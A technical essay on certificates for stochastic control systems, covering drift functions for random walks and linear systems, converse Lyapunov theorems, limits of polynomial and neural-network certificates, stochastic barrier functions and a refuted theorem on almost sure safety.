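A certificate for the gambler's system can still decrease on average at every positive state if the decrease is allowed to approach zero. Let V be √x for positive x and 0 in the goal. The graph of √x curves downwards, so the average of √(x − u) and √(x + u) is less than √x. In the remaining case, u = 2 at x = 1, the expected next value is √3/2, or about 0.87, which is also below V(1) = 1. Both actions therefore lower V on average at every positive state, by about u²/(8x^1.5) when x is large. For u = 1, the decrease is 0.29 at x = 1 and about 0.000125 at x = 100.

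This V proves that the system reaches its goal. Since √x grows without bound and has negative drift, Ville's inequality shows that the state almost surely stays below some finite level. While the state stays below any fixed level, a long enough run of downward steps eventually takes it to the goal. Drift and variant functions turn this two-part argument into a general rule.

The inequality for the total decrease shows how quickly the decrease has to fade. A fair walk that starts at 1 visits each positive state twice on average, so every V with nonnegative d satisfies

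2(d(1) + d(2) + d(3) + …) ≤ V(1).

The decreases must therefore have a finite sum, which rules out a decrease proportional to 1/x but allows one proportional to 1/x^1.5. For V = √x, the sum is exactly ½, so the two sides are equal. For V = x, every decrease is zero, and the whole starting value remains unused. Kordabad and colleagues call this remainder the harmonic part of V.

A numerical check can miss such a small decrease. At x = 10,000, √x is 100 and falls by about 0.000000125 per step, but neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near 100 are about 60 times that far apart. Evaluating V at more states with the same precision would not reveal the decrease, so a verifier needs an argument that covers all large x at once, such as one based on the curvature of √x.

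V = x also works for the fair walk, although its drift is zero. Whether it counts as a certificate depends on how one states the drift condition. Kordabad and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on linear systems, require strictly negative drift outside a bounded set. Their own example, |x| for the walk with uniform steps, has zero drift there. Their later paper on sum-of-squares certificates requires only that the drift be at most zero, which |x| satisfies. The strict condition can also be met by using √|x|, which has negative drift for |x| ≥ 1.

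### How a bounded region can hide the problem

Neural certificates usually cover a bounded region, and there the fair walk can have a certificate with uniform decrease. Suppose the state cannot go above N, and that from N the walk always steps back to N − 1. The function

V(x) = x(2N − x)

then decreases by exactly 1 on average at every state from 1 to N. It equals the expected time to reach 0. From x = 1 this is 2N − 1 steps, or 199 for N = 100 and 19,999 for N = 10,000.

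The certificate is correct for the walk with a wall. If the real system has such a wall, as a waiting room with a fixed number of seats does, the expected time to reach the goal is finite. But if the designer added the wall only to bound the training region, the expected time for the original walk is still infinite.

The numbers do contain warning signs. V reaches N² at the wall, so if we scale it to lie between 0 and 1, the decrease per step is only 1/N². A version of the walk with real-valued states also takes a lot of computation to verify. The slope of V is up to 2N, so the Lipschitz bound from the grid check requires every state to be less than 1/(4N) from a grid point. This takes about 2N² grid points, which is 20,000 for N = 100 and 200 million for N = 10,000.

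It therefore helps to repeat the search on larger regions and compare the time bounds V0/ε from the same start. For the fair walk from 1, even the best possible bound roughly doubles when N doubles. For the queue with α = 0.45, V = x gives a bound of 10 steps in every region. A growing bound does not prove that the expected time is infinite, because the search may have found a poor V.

Another option is to count leaving the region as a failure, as a reach-avoid certificate does. A fair walk starting at 1 reaches N before 0 with probability 1/N, so a reach-avoid supermartingale can prove any success probability below 1 − 1/N, which is 99.9% for N = 1,000. This bound approaches one as the region grows but stays below one for every bounded region.

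### Which linear systems reach their goal

The fair walk belongs to the family of linear systems with additive noise,

next x = Ax + Bw,

where x is now a vector, A and B are fixed matrices and w has mean zero. For this family, the 2025 paper by Kordabad and colleagues links almost sure reachability to the eigenvalues of A. A real eigenvalue is the factor by which A stretches vectors in some direction, and a pair of complex eigenvalues describes a rotation combined with stretching. The largest absolute value of any eigenvalue is the spectral radius.

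If the spectral radius is below one, a quadratic certificate exists. One is V(x) = xᵀQx, where Q solves AᵀQA = Q − I. At each step, the dynamics lower V by |x|² and the noise raises it by a constant on average. Far from the origin, V therefore decreases uniformly on average, so the expected time to reach the goal is finite.

At spectral radius one, quadratics can fail, as they do for the walk with steps uniform between −1 and 1. The drift of ax² + bx + c is a/3, which is positive because a must be positive. Raising the degree does not help the sum-of-squares search in the later paper by Kordabad and colleagues. That search requires a drift of at most −γ|x|² + λ for some γ > 0, which means uniform decrease far from the origin. By Foster's criterion, such a decrease would make the expected time to return to a bounded region finite. For this walk that time is infinite, so no polynomial can meet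 the requirement.

The table gives the full classification for bounded open goals that contain the origin. It assumes that the noise acts in every direction and, when the spectral radius is one, has a finite third absolute moment.

| Eigenvalues of A | Reached almost surely from every start? | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| All below one in absolute value | Yes | Finite |
| One or two of absolute value one, the others smaller, no larger Jordan blocks | Yes | Infinite from distant starts |
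| Three or more of absolute value one, the others smaller, no larger Jordan blocks | No | Infinite from some starts |
| Largest absolute value one, with a larger Jordan block at that value | No | Infinite from some starts |
| At least one above one in absolute value | No | Infinite from some starts |

An undamped spring under random disturbances has two eigenvalues of absolute value one, because without noise its position and velocity, suitably scaled, rotate around the origin. The spring almost surely comes as close to rest as we like, but the expected time to do so is infinite. Two of these springs together have four such eigenvalues, and almost surely they are both close to rest at the same moment only finitely many times.

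Almost sure reachability from every start fails when three or more eigenvalues have absolute value one, because the noise spreads the state over an ever larger volume. With n such eigenvalues, the state after k steps is typically about √k from the origin in each of n directions, so the chance of being in a fixed ball is roughly proportional to 1/k^(n/2). For n = 3 or more, these chances have a finite sum over all k, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma the state is almost surely in the ball only finitely often. If the state reached the ball almost surely from every start, it would return infinitely often, which is a contradiction. For n = 1 or 2 the sum is infinite, so this argument does not apply.

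In a Jordan block of size greater than one, one part of the state keeps adding to another, as a vehicle's speed adds to its position. Kordabad and colleagues show that for eigenvalues above one, the average state can outgrow the spread of the noise, and they reuse this argument for Jordan blocks. The argument fails for the vehicle, because its average position grows in proportion to the step number k, while the spread of its position grows like k^1.5. The result is still correct, because the spread of the speed grows like √k, so the chance that position and speed are both near zero at step k is roughly proportional to 1/k², which again has a finite sum.

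Noise must also act in every direction. In one of the paper's examples, A leaves a two-dimensional state unchanged and the noise always adds the same amount to both coordinates, so the difference between the coordinates never changes. If that difference starts at 10, the state never comes within distance 2 of the origin.

Kordabad, Majumdar and Soudjani (2026), in *Almost Sure Reachability in Continuous-time Stochastic Systems*, give the matching classification for linear stochastic differential equations. It uses the real parts of the eigenvalues, and the threshold is zero instead of one. They also simulated Brownian motion in one to four dimensions, with 100 runs each and a ball of radius 1 as the goal. The share of successful runs approached one in dimensions one and two but levelled off below one in dimensions three and four. Simulation alone would be weak evidence for this difference,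 because a two-dimensional Brownian motion can take a very long time to reach the ball. Starting at distance 2 from the ball's centre, it reaches the ball almost surely, but the chance that it has not done so after a million units of time is still about 10%. A three-dimensional Brownian motion starting at the same distance reaches the ball with probability exactly ½.

### Two dimensions and uneven noise

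With two eigenvalues of absolute value one, √|x| no longer works as a drift function. Noise along the line to the origin lowers √|x| on average, because its graph curves downwards in that direction, but sideways noise moves the state further from the origin and raises √|x| by more. Kordabad and colleagues instead use √(ln|x|), which grows much more slowly, and measure |x| with a weighted norm that A leaves unchanged.

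If the noise is independent with variance 1 in every direction of this norm, the two effects on √(ln|x|) almost cancel, and a small decrease remains. At distance r from the origin it is about

1/(8r²(ln r)^1.5),

which is roughly 0.0000013 at r = 100.

The 2025 preprint also claims a decrease for uneven noise, but its proof uses an inequality that then fails in some directions. The inequality requires noise along the line to the origin to make up at least half the total variance. Equal noise gives exactly half. If A leaves the state unchanged and the variances are 1 along the first axis and 4 along the second, then at (100, 0) only a fifth of the variance lies along that line, and √(ln|x|) rises by about 0.00003 per step on average. The paper has since appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control* (2026).

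The claim about reachability still holds. In this example, measuring distance as √(x1² + x2²/4) makes the variances equal, and √(ln|x|) decreases again far from the origin. If A is a quarter turn, this rescaling fails because A does not preserve the rescaled distance. But over two steps, each axis receives a total variance of 1 + 4 = 5, so the same V decreases when we compare every second state. For other rotations, a small correction to V that depends on the direction of x restores the decrease.

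## When the certificate lies outside the family searched

No family of functions contains a certificate with uniform decrease for the fair random walk. Other systems have certificates, but only ones that jump at some states or grow too slowly to be polynomials. A search limited to continuous functions in the first case, or to polynomials in the second, fails even though the controller works.

### A stable system with no continuous Lyapunov function

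Bardi and Cesaroni, in *Almost sure stabilizability of controlled degenerate diffusions*, start from a noise-free example that Nikolai Krasovskii gave in 1959:

dx/dt = y, dy/dt = −x + y r⁶ sin²(π/r²), with r² = x² + y².

Without the last term, the state would circle the origin at a fixed distance r. The last term pushes it outwards at the rate

dr/dt = r⁷ sin²θ sin²(π/r²),

where θ is the angle of the state. This push vanishes wherever 1/r² is a whole number, which happens on circles of radius 1, 0.707, 0.577, 0.5 and so on. A state that starts on one of these circles stays on it. A state that starts between two of them spirals outwards and approaches the outer circle but never crosses it. Since there are such circles arbitrarily close to the origin, a state that starts close enough to 0 stays close. The origin is therefore stable, although no other state ever converges to it.

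To prove stability without convergence, V only has to be zero at the origin, positive everywhere else and never rise along a trajectory. Suppose a continuous V meets these conditions inside the unit circle. On each of the special circles, the state keeps returning to where it started, so V is constant there. Between two neighbouring circles, a trajectory leads from right next to the inner one to right next to the outer one, so V is no larger on the outer circle than on the inner one. The values of V on the circles therefore never fall as we move inwards from the unit circle. But the circles shrink to the origin, where V is zero, so by continuity these values tend to zero. V would then have to be zero on the unit circle, which contradicts the requirement that it be positive there.

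### Noise between the circles

Bardi and Cesaroni study almost sure stability, which requires that for every η > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that a state starting within δ of the origin stays within η of it forever with probability one. Stability in probability requires only a probability close to one. To prove the stronger property, they require that, with probability one, V never increases along a trajectory, which is stricter than requiring a drift of at most zero.

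Noise can meet this requirement only if it moves the state along the level sets of V. For V = |x|², it must act at right angles to the line from the origin to the state. Suppose a state in the plane moves towards the origin at speed a|x| while Brownian noise of strength s|x| pushes it sideways. A sideways step from a circle always ends slightly outside it, and the sum of these outward movements is not random. On almost every trajectory, |x|² changes at the rate (s² − 2a)|x|². With s = 1, the state converges to the origin if a = 1 and moves steadily away if a = 0.4.

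In their main example, Bardi and Cesaroni add radial noise to Krasovskii's system:

dr = r⁷ sin²θ sin²(π/r²) dt + σ sin²(π/r²) dW,

where W is Brownian motion and σ is positive between the circles. Both terms vanish on the circles, so the state still cannot cross them, and the origin is almost surely stable. Inside a ring between two circles, however, the noise pushes the state both inwards and outwards. If V depended on r there, one of these pushes would raise it, so V must be constant across the ring. A continuous V would then have the same value on all the circles, and that value would have to be zero.

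Bardi and Cesaroni prove stability with a discontinuous V that increases in steps away from the origin. On each ring, V equals the radius of the inner circle, so it is 0.5 for 0.5 < r ≤ 0.577, 0.577 for 0.577 < r ≤ 0.707, and 0.707 for 0.707 < r ≤ 1. Each ring includes its outer circle, so V takes the lower value at each jump.

A function with this last feature is lower semicontinuous. Close to any state, its values may be much higher than at the state itself, but not much lower. Equivalently, for every level c, the set where V ≤ c includes its boundary. Here these sets are discs, and the proof shows that the state can never leave them. The discs shrink to the origin because V is continuous at 0, despite its jumps elsewhere.

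Replacing "never rises" with "has drift at most zero" does not always make a continuous V possible. When σ = r⁷, the outward push outweighs the noise over many turns, and almost every trajectory that starts inside a ring approaches its outer circle. If V is continuous and has drift at most zero, its value on the outer circle cannot exceed its value at any starting state in the ring, including those right next to the inner circle. This leads to the same contradiction as in Krasovskii's example.

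### Properties that guarantee a continuous certificate

Both examples are stable but do not converge to the goal, and the noise in the second vanishes on infinitely many circles. Under stronger assumptions, several converse theorems guarantee a more regular V. Cesaroni's *A converse Lyapunov theorem for almost sure stabilizability* has the weakest conclusion in the table below, and it also describes the older results by Harold Kushner and Rafail Khasminskii.

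| Theorem | System | Property | Further assumptions | V that must exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kushner | Stochastic differential equation, fixed policy | Uniform asymptotic stability in probability | None on the directions of the noise | Continuous |
| Khasminskii | Stochastic differential equation, fixed policy | Stability in probability | Noise acts in every direction at every state except the goal | Twice continuously differentiable, except possibly at the goal |
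| Cesaroni | Stochastic differential equation, actions still to be chosen | Some control makes the goal almost surely stable | Dynamics and noise are Lipschitz in the state; actions come from a closed, bounded set; mixing two actions has the same effect as some third action | Lower semicontinuous, and continuous at the goal |
| Teel and colleagues | Discrete time, fixed policy | Asymptotic stability in probability | For each disturbance, the next state depends continuously on the present one | Continuous, and smooth outside the goal |

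Kushner's V may not be differentiable, so his theorem states the decrease in terms of the average change of V over short times. In *Stabilization of Controlled Diffusions and Zubov's Method* (2006), Camilli, Cesaroni and colleagues wrote that nobody knew whether a smooth V exists in general when the noise does not act in every direction.

Cesaroni constructs V explicitly, with V(x) the smallest radius r for which some control keeps the state within r of the goal forever, with probability one. In the example with rings, this is the radius of the ring's outer circle, so V is another staircase. The control may depend on the whole history of the noise, so the theorem does not provide a policy that depends only on the present state. Another paper by Cesaroni, *Lyapunov stabilizability of controlled diffusions via a superoptimality principle for viscosity solutions*, reports that V can be continuous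 near the goal if some control also makes the state converge there, uniformly and in probability.

Teel and colleagues first prove that asymptotic stability in probability survives small changes to the dynamics, with larger changes allowed further from the goal. They then construct a Lyapunov function V for the changed system and use the margin between the two systems to smooth it. They also allow the same disturbance to lead to several possible next states.

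Khasminskii's exception for the goal itself is necessary. Nishimura and Hoshino (2019), in *Non-Smooth Stochastic Lyapunov Functions With Weak Extension of Viscosity Solutions*, point out that a stochastic system with smooth dynamics may need a V that is not smooth at the goal, which never happens without noise. One such system is dx = 0.4x dt + x dW, which converges to 0 only because of its noise. For positive x, the condition

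0.4xV′(x) + ½x²V″(x) ≤ 0

says exactly that x^0.8 V′(x) never increases with x. So if V has slope 1 at x = 1, its slope is at least 40 at x = 0.01 and at least 1,585 at x = 0.0001. Every V for this system has infinite slope at the goal. A network with ReLU or tanh activations has bounded slope on any bounded region, so no such network can satisfy the condition all the way down to 0. If the goal is |x| ≤ 0.01 instead, a finite slope is enough.

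### Policies that switch

A policy that jumps between actions can also rule out a continuous certificate. Suppose the state is a nonnegative number, the goal is x < ½, and the closed loop is

next x = 1 if x > 1, and next x = 0 otherwise.

The system reaches its goal in at most two steps. The number of steps remaining is 0 in the goal, 1 for x from ½ to 1, and 2 for x above 1. This function decreases by 1 per step, but it jumps at x = 1. Every V with uniform decrease has to jump there, because it must satisfy V(1) ≤ V(x) − ε for every x above 1, however close x is to 1.

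The jump reflects a weakness of the controller. If an error adds 0.001 to the state at every step, a state that should arrive at 1 arrives at 1.001. The controller sends it to 1 again, the error brings it back to 1.001, and the state never reaches the goal. Changing the first rule to "next x = 0.9 if x > 1" fixes this. V(x) = x now decreases by at least 0.1 at every step outside the goal, and the controller tolerates any error below 0.1.

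*Preliminary results on the existence of continuous Lyapunov functions* (Teel, 2009) links continuity of the Lyapunov function V to robustness for discrete-time stochastic systems. *Discrete-time stochastic control systems* (Grammatico, Subbaraman and Teel, 2013) extends this to policies that may be discontinuous, such as those that solve an optimisation problem at each step. It proves that if a continuous stochastic Lyapunov function exists, asymptotic stability in probability is preserved under sufficiently small errors, even when an adversary chooses them. The permitted error size can depend on the state.

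The errors must be strictly causal, meaning they can depend on past disturbances but not on the one about to occur. A contrived system shows why. The disturbance w is uniform between 0 and 1, and the next state is 0 unless x − w is rational, in which case the state stays at x. This exception has probability zero, so V = |x| has an expected next value of 0. But an adversary who already knows w can always make the difference rational by shifting x by an arbitrarily small amount, and can therefore keep the state away from 0 forever. If the adversary has to choose the shift before w is drawn, the exception still has probability zero. Real errors can depend on the current disturbance if, for example, the same gust of wind moves a drone and shakes its sensor.

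### A polynomial system with no polynomial certificate

Even when a smooth V exists, it may not belong to the template. Polynomials are a popular template because convex optimisation can search for their coefficients. The search requires V and its decrease to be sums of squares, which cannot be negative. Polynomial certificates also seem natural for the many systems whose dynamics are polynomial.

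Amir Ali Ahmadi, Miroslav Krstic and Pablo Parrilo disproved this for noise-free systems in *A globally asymptotically stable polynomial vector field with no polynomial Lyapunov function* (2011). Their example is

dx/dt = −x + xy, dy/dt = −y.

*A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients* (Ahmadi and El Khadir, 2018) gives the Lyapunov function ln(1 + x²) + y² for the system ẋ = −x + xy, ẏ = −y. While y is above 1, x grows, and a trajectory that starts at (k, k) later passes through (e^(k−1), 1). From (10, 10), x reaches about 8,100 after 2.3 units of time. A polynomial that grows in every direction has a value at (k, k) that increases like a power of k, but its value at (e^(k−1), 1) increases at least exponentially. For large k the polynomial therefore rises along the trajectory, so it cannot be a Lyapunov function. The logarithm turns the exponential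 growth of x into linear growth, which the fall in y² more than offsets.

Kordabad and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on almost sure reachability, adapt the example to discrete time and add noise. The state consists of two positive numbers ξ and η, with

next ξ = ½ξ(1 + η + w), next η = ½η,

where w is uniform between −1 and 1. The goal is the set where both numbers are below 1. Since η halves at every step, it soon becomes small. After that, ξ also halves on average, and the system reaches its goal almost surely.

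Their certificate is V = ln(1 + ξ) + η². The logarithm curves downwards, so replacing w by its average, zero, can only raise the expected next value. The drift is therefore at most

ln[(1 + ½ξ(1 + η))/(1 + ξ)] − ¾η².

If η ≥ 1, the fraction is at most (1 + η)/2, and the bound is at most −0.75. If η < 1 and ξ ≥ 1, the fraction is at most (3 + η)/4, and the bound is below −0.25. These two cases cover every state outside the goal, so V decreases uniformly and the expected time to the goal is at most 4V0, whereas it was infinite for the fair random walk.

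(The 2025 preprint uses V − 2 as its variant function. That function is negative at some states outside the goal, such as ξ = 6 and η = 0.1, but V − ½ works.)

No polynomial can replace V as a drift function. Suppose the system starts at ξ = η = 2ⁱ. It takes i steps for η to fall to 1. Because 1 + w is never negative, each step multiplies ξ by at least η/2, whatever the noise. These factors are at least 2^(i−1), then 2^(i−2), and so on down to 1. When η reaches 1, ξ is therefore at least

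2ⁱ × 2^(i−1) × … × 2 × 1 = 2^(i(i+1)/2).

From ξ = η = 1,024, ξ climbs to at least 2⁵⁵, or about 3.6 × 10¹⁶, in ten steps.

A polynomial of degree d is at most of order 2^(di) at the start. If it grows without bound in every direction, it is at least of order 2^(i(i+1)/2) when η reaches 1. Once i is well above 2d, the second number is larger, but a drift of at most zero would prevent the expected value from rising. The same comparison applies even though a drift function may have positive drift in some bounded set. Kordabad and colleagues start from η = 2ⁱu, with u so large that the state stays outside that set until η has fallen to u. By contrast, V = ln(1 + ξ) + η² is about a million when η starts at 1,024 and at most 46 ten steps later.

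The argument depends on starting states that are arbitrarily far away. For a bounded set of starting states, a polynomial certificate exists. Because the noise is bounded and η halves at every step, every trajectory stays in some larger bounded region, where a polynomial can match V to within 0.1 by the Weierstrass approximation theorem. The polynomial's drift then differs from that of V by at most 0.2 and is still below −0.05 outside the goal. But the larger region can be enormous. If ξ and η start at no more than 10, ξ can get close to 1,360. If they start at no more than 100, it can get close to 490 million.

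### When growth is not the obstacle

Ahmadi conjectured that polynomial certificates would be enough for homogeneous systems, in which every term of the dynamics has the same degree. Such a system behaves the same way at every distance from the origin, except for its speed, so comparing growth rates cannot rule out polynomials.

Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, disproved the conjecture with a counterexample that they found using OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol Pro. They also checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean. In polar coordinates, their system is

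dr/dt = r³(−1 + 5cos 2θ), dθ/dt = r².

As the state circles the origin, its distance from the origin rises and falls, with a net decrease in each half turn. The function H = r²e^(−5 sin 2θ) compensates for these swings and decreases steadily. On each level set of H, the largest distance from the origin is about 148 times the smallest.

Polynomials cannot vary with the angle in the right way. Let p(θ) be the values of a positive homogeneous polynomial of degree 2N on the unit circle, and let g = p′/(2Np). The polynomial never rises along a trajectory only if

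g(θ) ≤ 1 − 5cos 2θ

at every angle. The difference between the two sides is then nonnegative and has average 1. Its second Fourier coefficient, the average of the function times e^(−2iθ), is therefore at most 1 in size. The same coefficient of 5cos 2θ is 5/2, so that of g must be at least 3/2 in size. Liu and Fitzsimmons factor p to show that it is always below 1, however high the degree.

The result also excludes real-analytic functions, which equal their Taylor series near each point. If a real-analytic V were a Lyapunov function near the origin, the lowest-degree terms of its Taylor series would form a polynomial of the excluded kind. Networks with tanh activations are real-analytic, so no tanh network of any size is a Lyapunov function for this system on any neighbourhood of the origin. The obstacle disappears if the certificate only has to work outside a small ball around the origin.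 ReLU networks avoid the obstacle even near the origin, because their level sets there can be polygons that follow those of H.

Other systems have a polynomial Lyapunov function, but its degree is higher than the search covers. Ahmadi's *On the Difficulty of Deciding Asymptotic Stability of Cubic Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2011) describes a family of stable cubic systems with two state variables in which, for every degree d, some member has no polynomial Lyapunov function of degree d or less. The number of variables and the degree of the dynamics are therefore not enough to determine when a search can stop. Even at a sufficient degree, a sum-of-squares search can miss a valid polynomial, because some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares. Ahmadi and Parrilo give an example in *Converse Results on Existence of Sum of Squares Lyapunov Functions*.

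### Neural networks on a bounded region

Neural networks are a much larger template than polynomials of a fixed degree. On a bounded region, a large enough network can match any continuous V to within any chosen error δ. In discrete time, the network's drift then differs from V's by at most 2δ. An error of 0.1 is therefore small enough for the system with ξ and η, as it was for polynomials.

The required accuracy is higher where V decreases only slightly, as √x does for the fair random walk far from its goal. Near an equilibrium the decrease usually tends to zero, so no fixed error is small enough all the way to the goal. This is another reason to use a small ball as the goal.

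In continuous time, as with the Brockett integrator, a network can closely match the values of a Lyapunov function V and still fail as a certificate. Adding the ripple 0.001 sin(1000x) to x² changes its values by at most 0.001, but its slope by up to 1 and its second derivative by up to 1,000. For dx/dt = −x, the new function then rises along parts of the trajectory between x = ½ and x = 0. A network with smooth activations can also match V's first and second derivatives, provided they are continuous. Khasminskii's theorem guarantees such a V outside the goal when the noise acts in every direction.

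If every valid V has a jump, no continuous network can be a valid certificate. For the policy that switches at x = 1, a network whose slope is at most L violates the decrease condition at every x between 1 and 1 + ε/L. More training can make the network steeper and this interval narrower, but the verifier will keep finding counterexamples just above 1. Counterexamples that cluster along a surface where the policy switches are therefore a reason to examine the policy. If small errors cannot make the state stall there, the designer can train a separate network on each side of the surface and let V jump across it.

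## Certifying that a system never leaves a safe set

A control Lyapunov function proves that some controller can bring the state to its goal. Many tasks also require the state to stay inside a safe set, as when a car has to keep to its lane. Barrier functions prove that the state does not cross the boundary of this set, whether or not it makes progress towards a goal.

Without noise, let h be a function that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. In continuous time, h is a barrier function if

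dh/dt ≥ −h

everywhere in the safe set. From a start with value h0, h is then at least h0e⁻ᵗ at time t, so it never reaches zero. The state may approach the boundary, but only ever more slowly. If the policy is still to be chosen, h is a control barrier function when some available action satisfies the inequality at each state.

An older condition required that h never fall. *Safety Margins of Inverse Optimal ISSf Controllers* (2025) gives dx/dt = −x as a safe system for which this is too strict. If the safe set is x ≥ 0, any h is zero at x = 0 and positive for x > 0, so h must fall as the state approaches 0. The newer condition holds for this system with h = x.

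Every CLF V supplies barrier functions of the form h = c − V, since the state cannot leave the set V ≤ c while V falls. But a barrier function need not supply a CLF. For example, if the next state is 1.2x + u with |u| ≤ 1, the policy u = −0.2x holds every state between −5 and 5 in place, so the system stays safe but never moves closer to 0.

For noise-free systems, *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability* (2024) proves that if some controller keeps the state in the set h ≥ 0, and the gradient of h is nonzero on the boundary, then h satisfies a slightly generalised form of the condition. This holds even when the set is unbounded.

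### Why safety rarely lasts forever

The stable system from earlier, next x = 0.5x + w with Gaussian noise w of variance 1, almost surely leaves the safe set eventually if that set is the interval from −5 to 5. From any state in the interval, the chance of leaving at the next step is at least 5.7 × 10⁻⁷, its value at x = 0. The chance of staying for N steps is therefore at most (1 − 5.7 × 10⁻⁷)ᴺ, which tends to zero as N grows.

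A better controller can only delay the exit. Even if it cancels the term 0.5x completely, the next x equals w, and the system still leaves the safe set after about 1.7 million steps on average. The original system, starting from x = 0, takes about 68,000 steps. Those 68,000 steps last 11 minutes at a hundred steps a second and almost eight years at one step an hour, so the certainty of exit may or may not matter in practice.

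Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, say that over an infinite horizon, either the safe set contains a region that the system never leaves, or the probability of staying safe is zero, as with additive Gaussian noise. This dichotomy holds for the interval above but can fail for an unbounded safe set. An example is next x = x + 1 + w with safe set x ≥ 0. The system has some chance of leaving at the next step from every state, yet e^(−2x) has zero drift and is at least 1 outside the safe set. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever leaving from x = 10 is at most e⁻²⁰, about two in a billion. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) treats both bounded and unbounded safe regions under Gaussian disturbances.

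### Bounds for a limited number of steps

For a bounded safe set, the useful question is usually how likely the state is to leave within N steps. A stochastic barrier function V is nonnegative everywhere and at least 1 on the unsafe states. If its drift is at most β at every safe state, the chance of becoming unsafe within N steps is at most

V0 + βN.

Here β can be positive, so V may rise by up to β per step on average. The proof is that of Ville's inequality, adjusted for this rise.

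For the system 0.5x + w, we can start with the function x². Its drift is 1 − 0.75x², which is at most 1, and x² is at least 25 outside the safe set. Dividing x² by 25 gives β = 1/25 and, if the system starts at x = 0, V0 = 0. The probability of leaving the safe set within N steps is therefore at most N/25, which is uninformative once N reaches 25.

A direct calculation gives a much tighter bound. Starting from x = 0, the state after any number of steps is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance below 4/3, so its chance of being outside the interval at any given step is at most 0.0015%. Summing over 1,000 steps bounds the chance of ever leaving the interval in that time by about 1.5%. But this union bound requires the distribution of the state at every step, while a barrier function requires only the one-step dynamics. That distribution is easy to compute for a linear system with Gaussian noise,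 but usually impossible to compute for a closed loop with a neural policy.

Functions that stay low in the middle of the interval and rise steeply near its ends narrow the gap:

| Function before scaling | Largest drift in the safe set | Value at ±5 | Steps until the bound reaches 100% | Bound for 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 1 | 25 | 25 | None |
| x⁴ | 3.6 | 625 | 174 | None |
| e^(x²/3) − 1 | 0.95 | 4,159 | 4,380 | 23% |

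The best possible V is built from the expected exit time. Let M(x) be the expected number of steps for the state to leave the interval when it starts at x. Inside the interval, M falls by 1 per step on average, so V(x) = 1 − M(x)/M(0) has drift exactly 1/M(0). V is 0 at the start, x = 0, and 1 outside the interval. The probability of leaving within N steps is therefore at most N/M(0), or about 1.5% for 1,000 steps, which is the same as the union bound.

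No other V gives a bound below N/M(0) from this start. If we stop the process when it exits, V is at least 1 at that point, and its expected value is at most V0 + βM(0). So V0 + βM(0) ≥ 1, which implies V0 + βN ≥ N/M(0) for N below M(0). The tightness of the method depends on whether early exits are about as frequent as the average exit time suggests. They are for 0.5x + w, because its position has little effect on where it is a few steps later.

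### Barrier functions and finite abstractions

In an example by Laurenti and Lahijanian, early exits are much rarer than one would expect from the average. A random walk with Gaussian steps of standard deviation 0.1 starts between −0.25 and 0.25 and must stay in the safe set, the interval from −1 to 1, for ten steps. From the worst starting point, it does so with a probability of about 99%, but a polynomial barrier function of degree four proves only that the probability is at least 82.75%.

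A better polynomial would not close this gap. From 0.25 the walk takes about 106 steps on average to leave, so no barrier function with a constant β can give a failure bound below 10/106, which limits the provable probability of staying safe to about 91%. The walk needs time to spread out to the boundary, but the method adds the same amount to the failure bound at every step.

Laurenti and Lahijanian compare barrier functions with finite abstractions, which replace the system by a Markov chain on a grid of cells. For each pair of cells, the program computes the lowest and highest probability of moving from a point in the first cell to the second. It then works backwards from the last step, always assuming the worst probabilities within these limits. With 20 cells of width 0.1, this proves that the random walk stays safe with probability at least 75.6%, which is less than the polynomial proves.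 With 100 cells of width 0.02, it proves at least 97.5%.

Abstractions and barrier functions both approximate the same backward calculation. The exact calculation starts with a function that is 1 on unsafe states and 0 on safe ones, and at each step back it replaces the value at every safe state with the expected next value. After N steps, this gives the probability of becoming unsafe within N steps. An abstraction rounds up within each cell, and Laurenti and Lahijanian prove that this error goes to zero as the cells shrink. A barrier function starts from a larger function and replaces the expected increase at each state with the largest expected increase at any state.

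Starting from the exact function does not help in building a barrier function. For the random walk, the function that is 1 on unsafe states and 0 elsewhere rises by about ½ on average in one step from the edge of the safe set, because half of all steps from there lead out. With β = ½, the bound on the probability of leaving reaches 1 after two steps, so it is useless.

Like the grid checks for neural certificates, abstractions need far more cells in higher dimensions, and the program must solve a small optimisation problem for every cell and every step. A barrier function requires only one optimisation problem, although it also grows quickly with the dimension.

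### A false theorem about almost sure safety

In continuous time, one paper seemed to offer much more than a bound for finitely many steps. Clark (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, published in the journal *Automatica* in 2021, claimed safety forever with probability one under a mild condition. The condition uses the expected rate of change Gh, where G is the infinitesimal generator. At every state with h > 0, some action has to satisfy

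Gh ≥ −h.

Clark called such an h a zero control barrier function. The condition looks like a natural extension of dh/dt ≥ −h, and it does not require large actions near the boundary. Clark also reported that the method kept several simulated agents safe from collisions. At least five later papers relied on the guarantee.

*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refuted the theorem, with Clark himself as a co-author. The counterexample is uncontrolled Brownian motion, dx = dW, with safe set x ≥ 0 and h(x) = x. The expected rate of change of x is zero, which is at least −x for every positive x, so the condition holds. But Brownian motion that starts at 1 has a 32% chance of becoming negative within one unit of time and a 92% chance within 100 units, and it almost surely does so eventually.

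The condition limits how fast the average of h can fall. Without noise there is only one trajectory, so the average is the value of h along that trajectory. With noise, high values of h on some trajectories can offset negative values on others.

Clark's proof tries to bound h from below on each trajectory by comparing it with a second process U that starts at a small level θ. While h is above θ, U stays constant. While h is below θ, U has the same noise as h and a constant downward drift of size θ, which is at least as strong as any downward drift the condition allows h there. Clark then argues by induction, from one crossing of θ to the next, that h is always at least U and that U never exceeds θ. Since U is unlikely to fall far below zero within a fixed time, h would be too.

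The induction covers all times only if finitely many crossings occur before any given time. Brownian motion violates this condition. Once it reaches θ, it has a 50% chance of being below θ after any further period, however short. The chance that it crosses immediately is therefore at least 50%, and by a zero-one law that chance is either 0 or 1, so it must be 1. For the same reason, it immediately crosses back. So all the crossing times in the proof after the start are the same instant, and the induction covers no later time.

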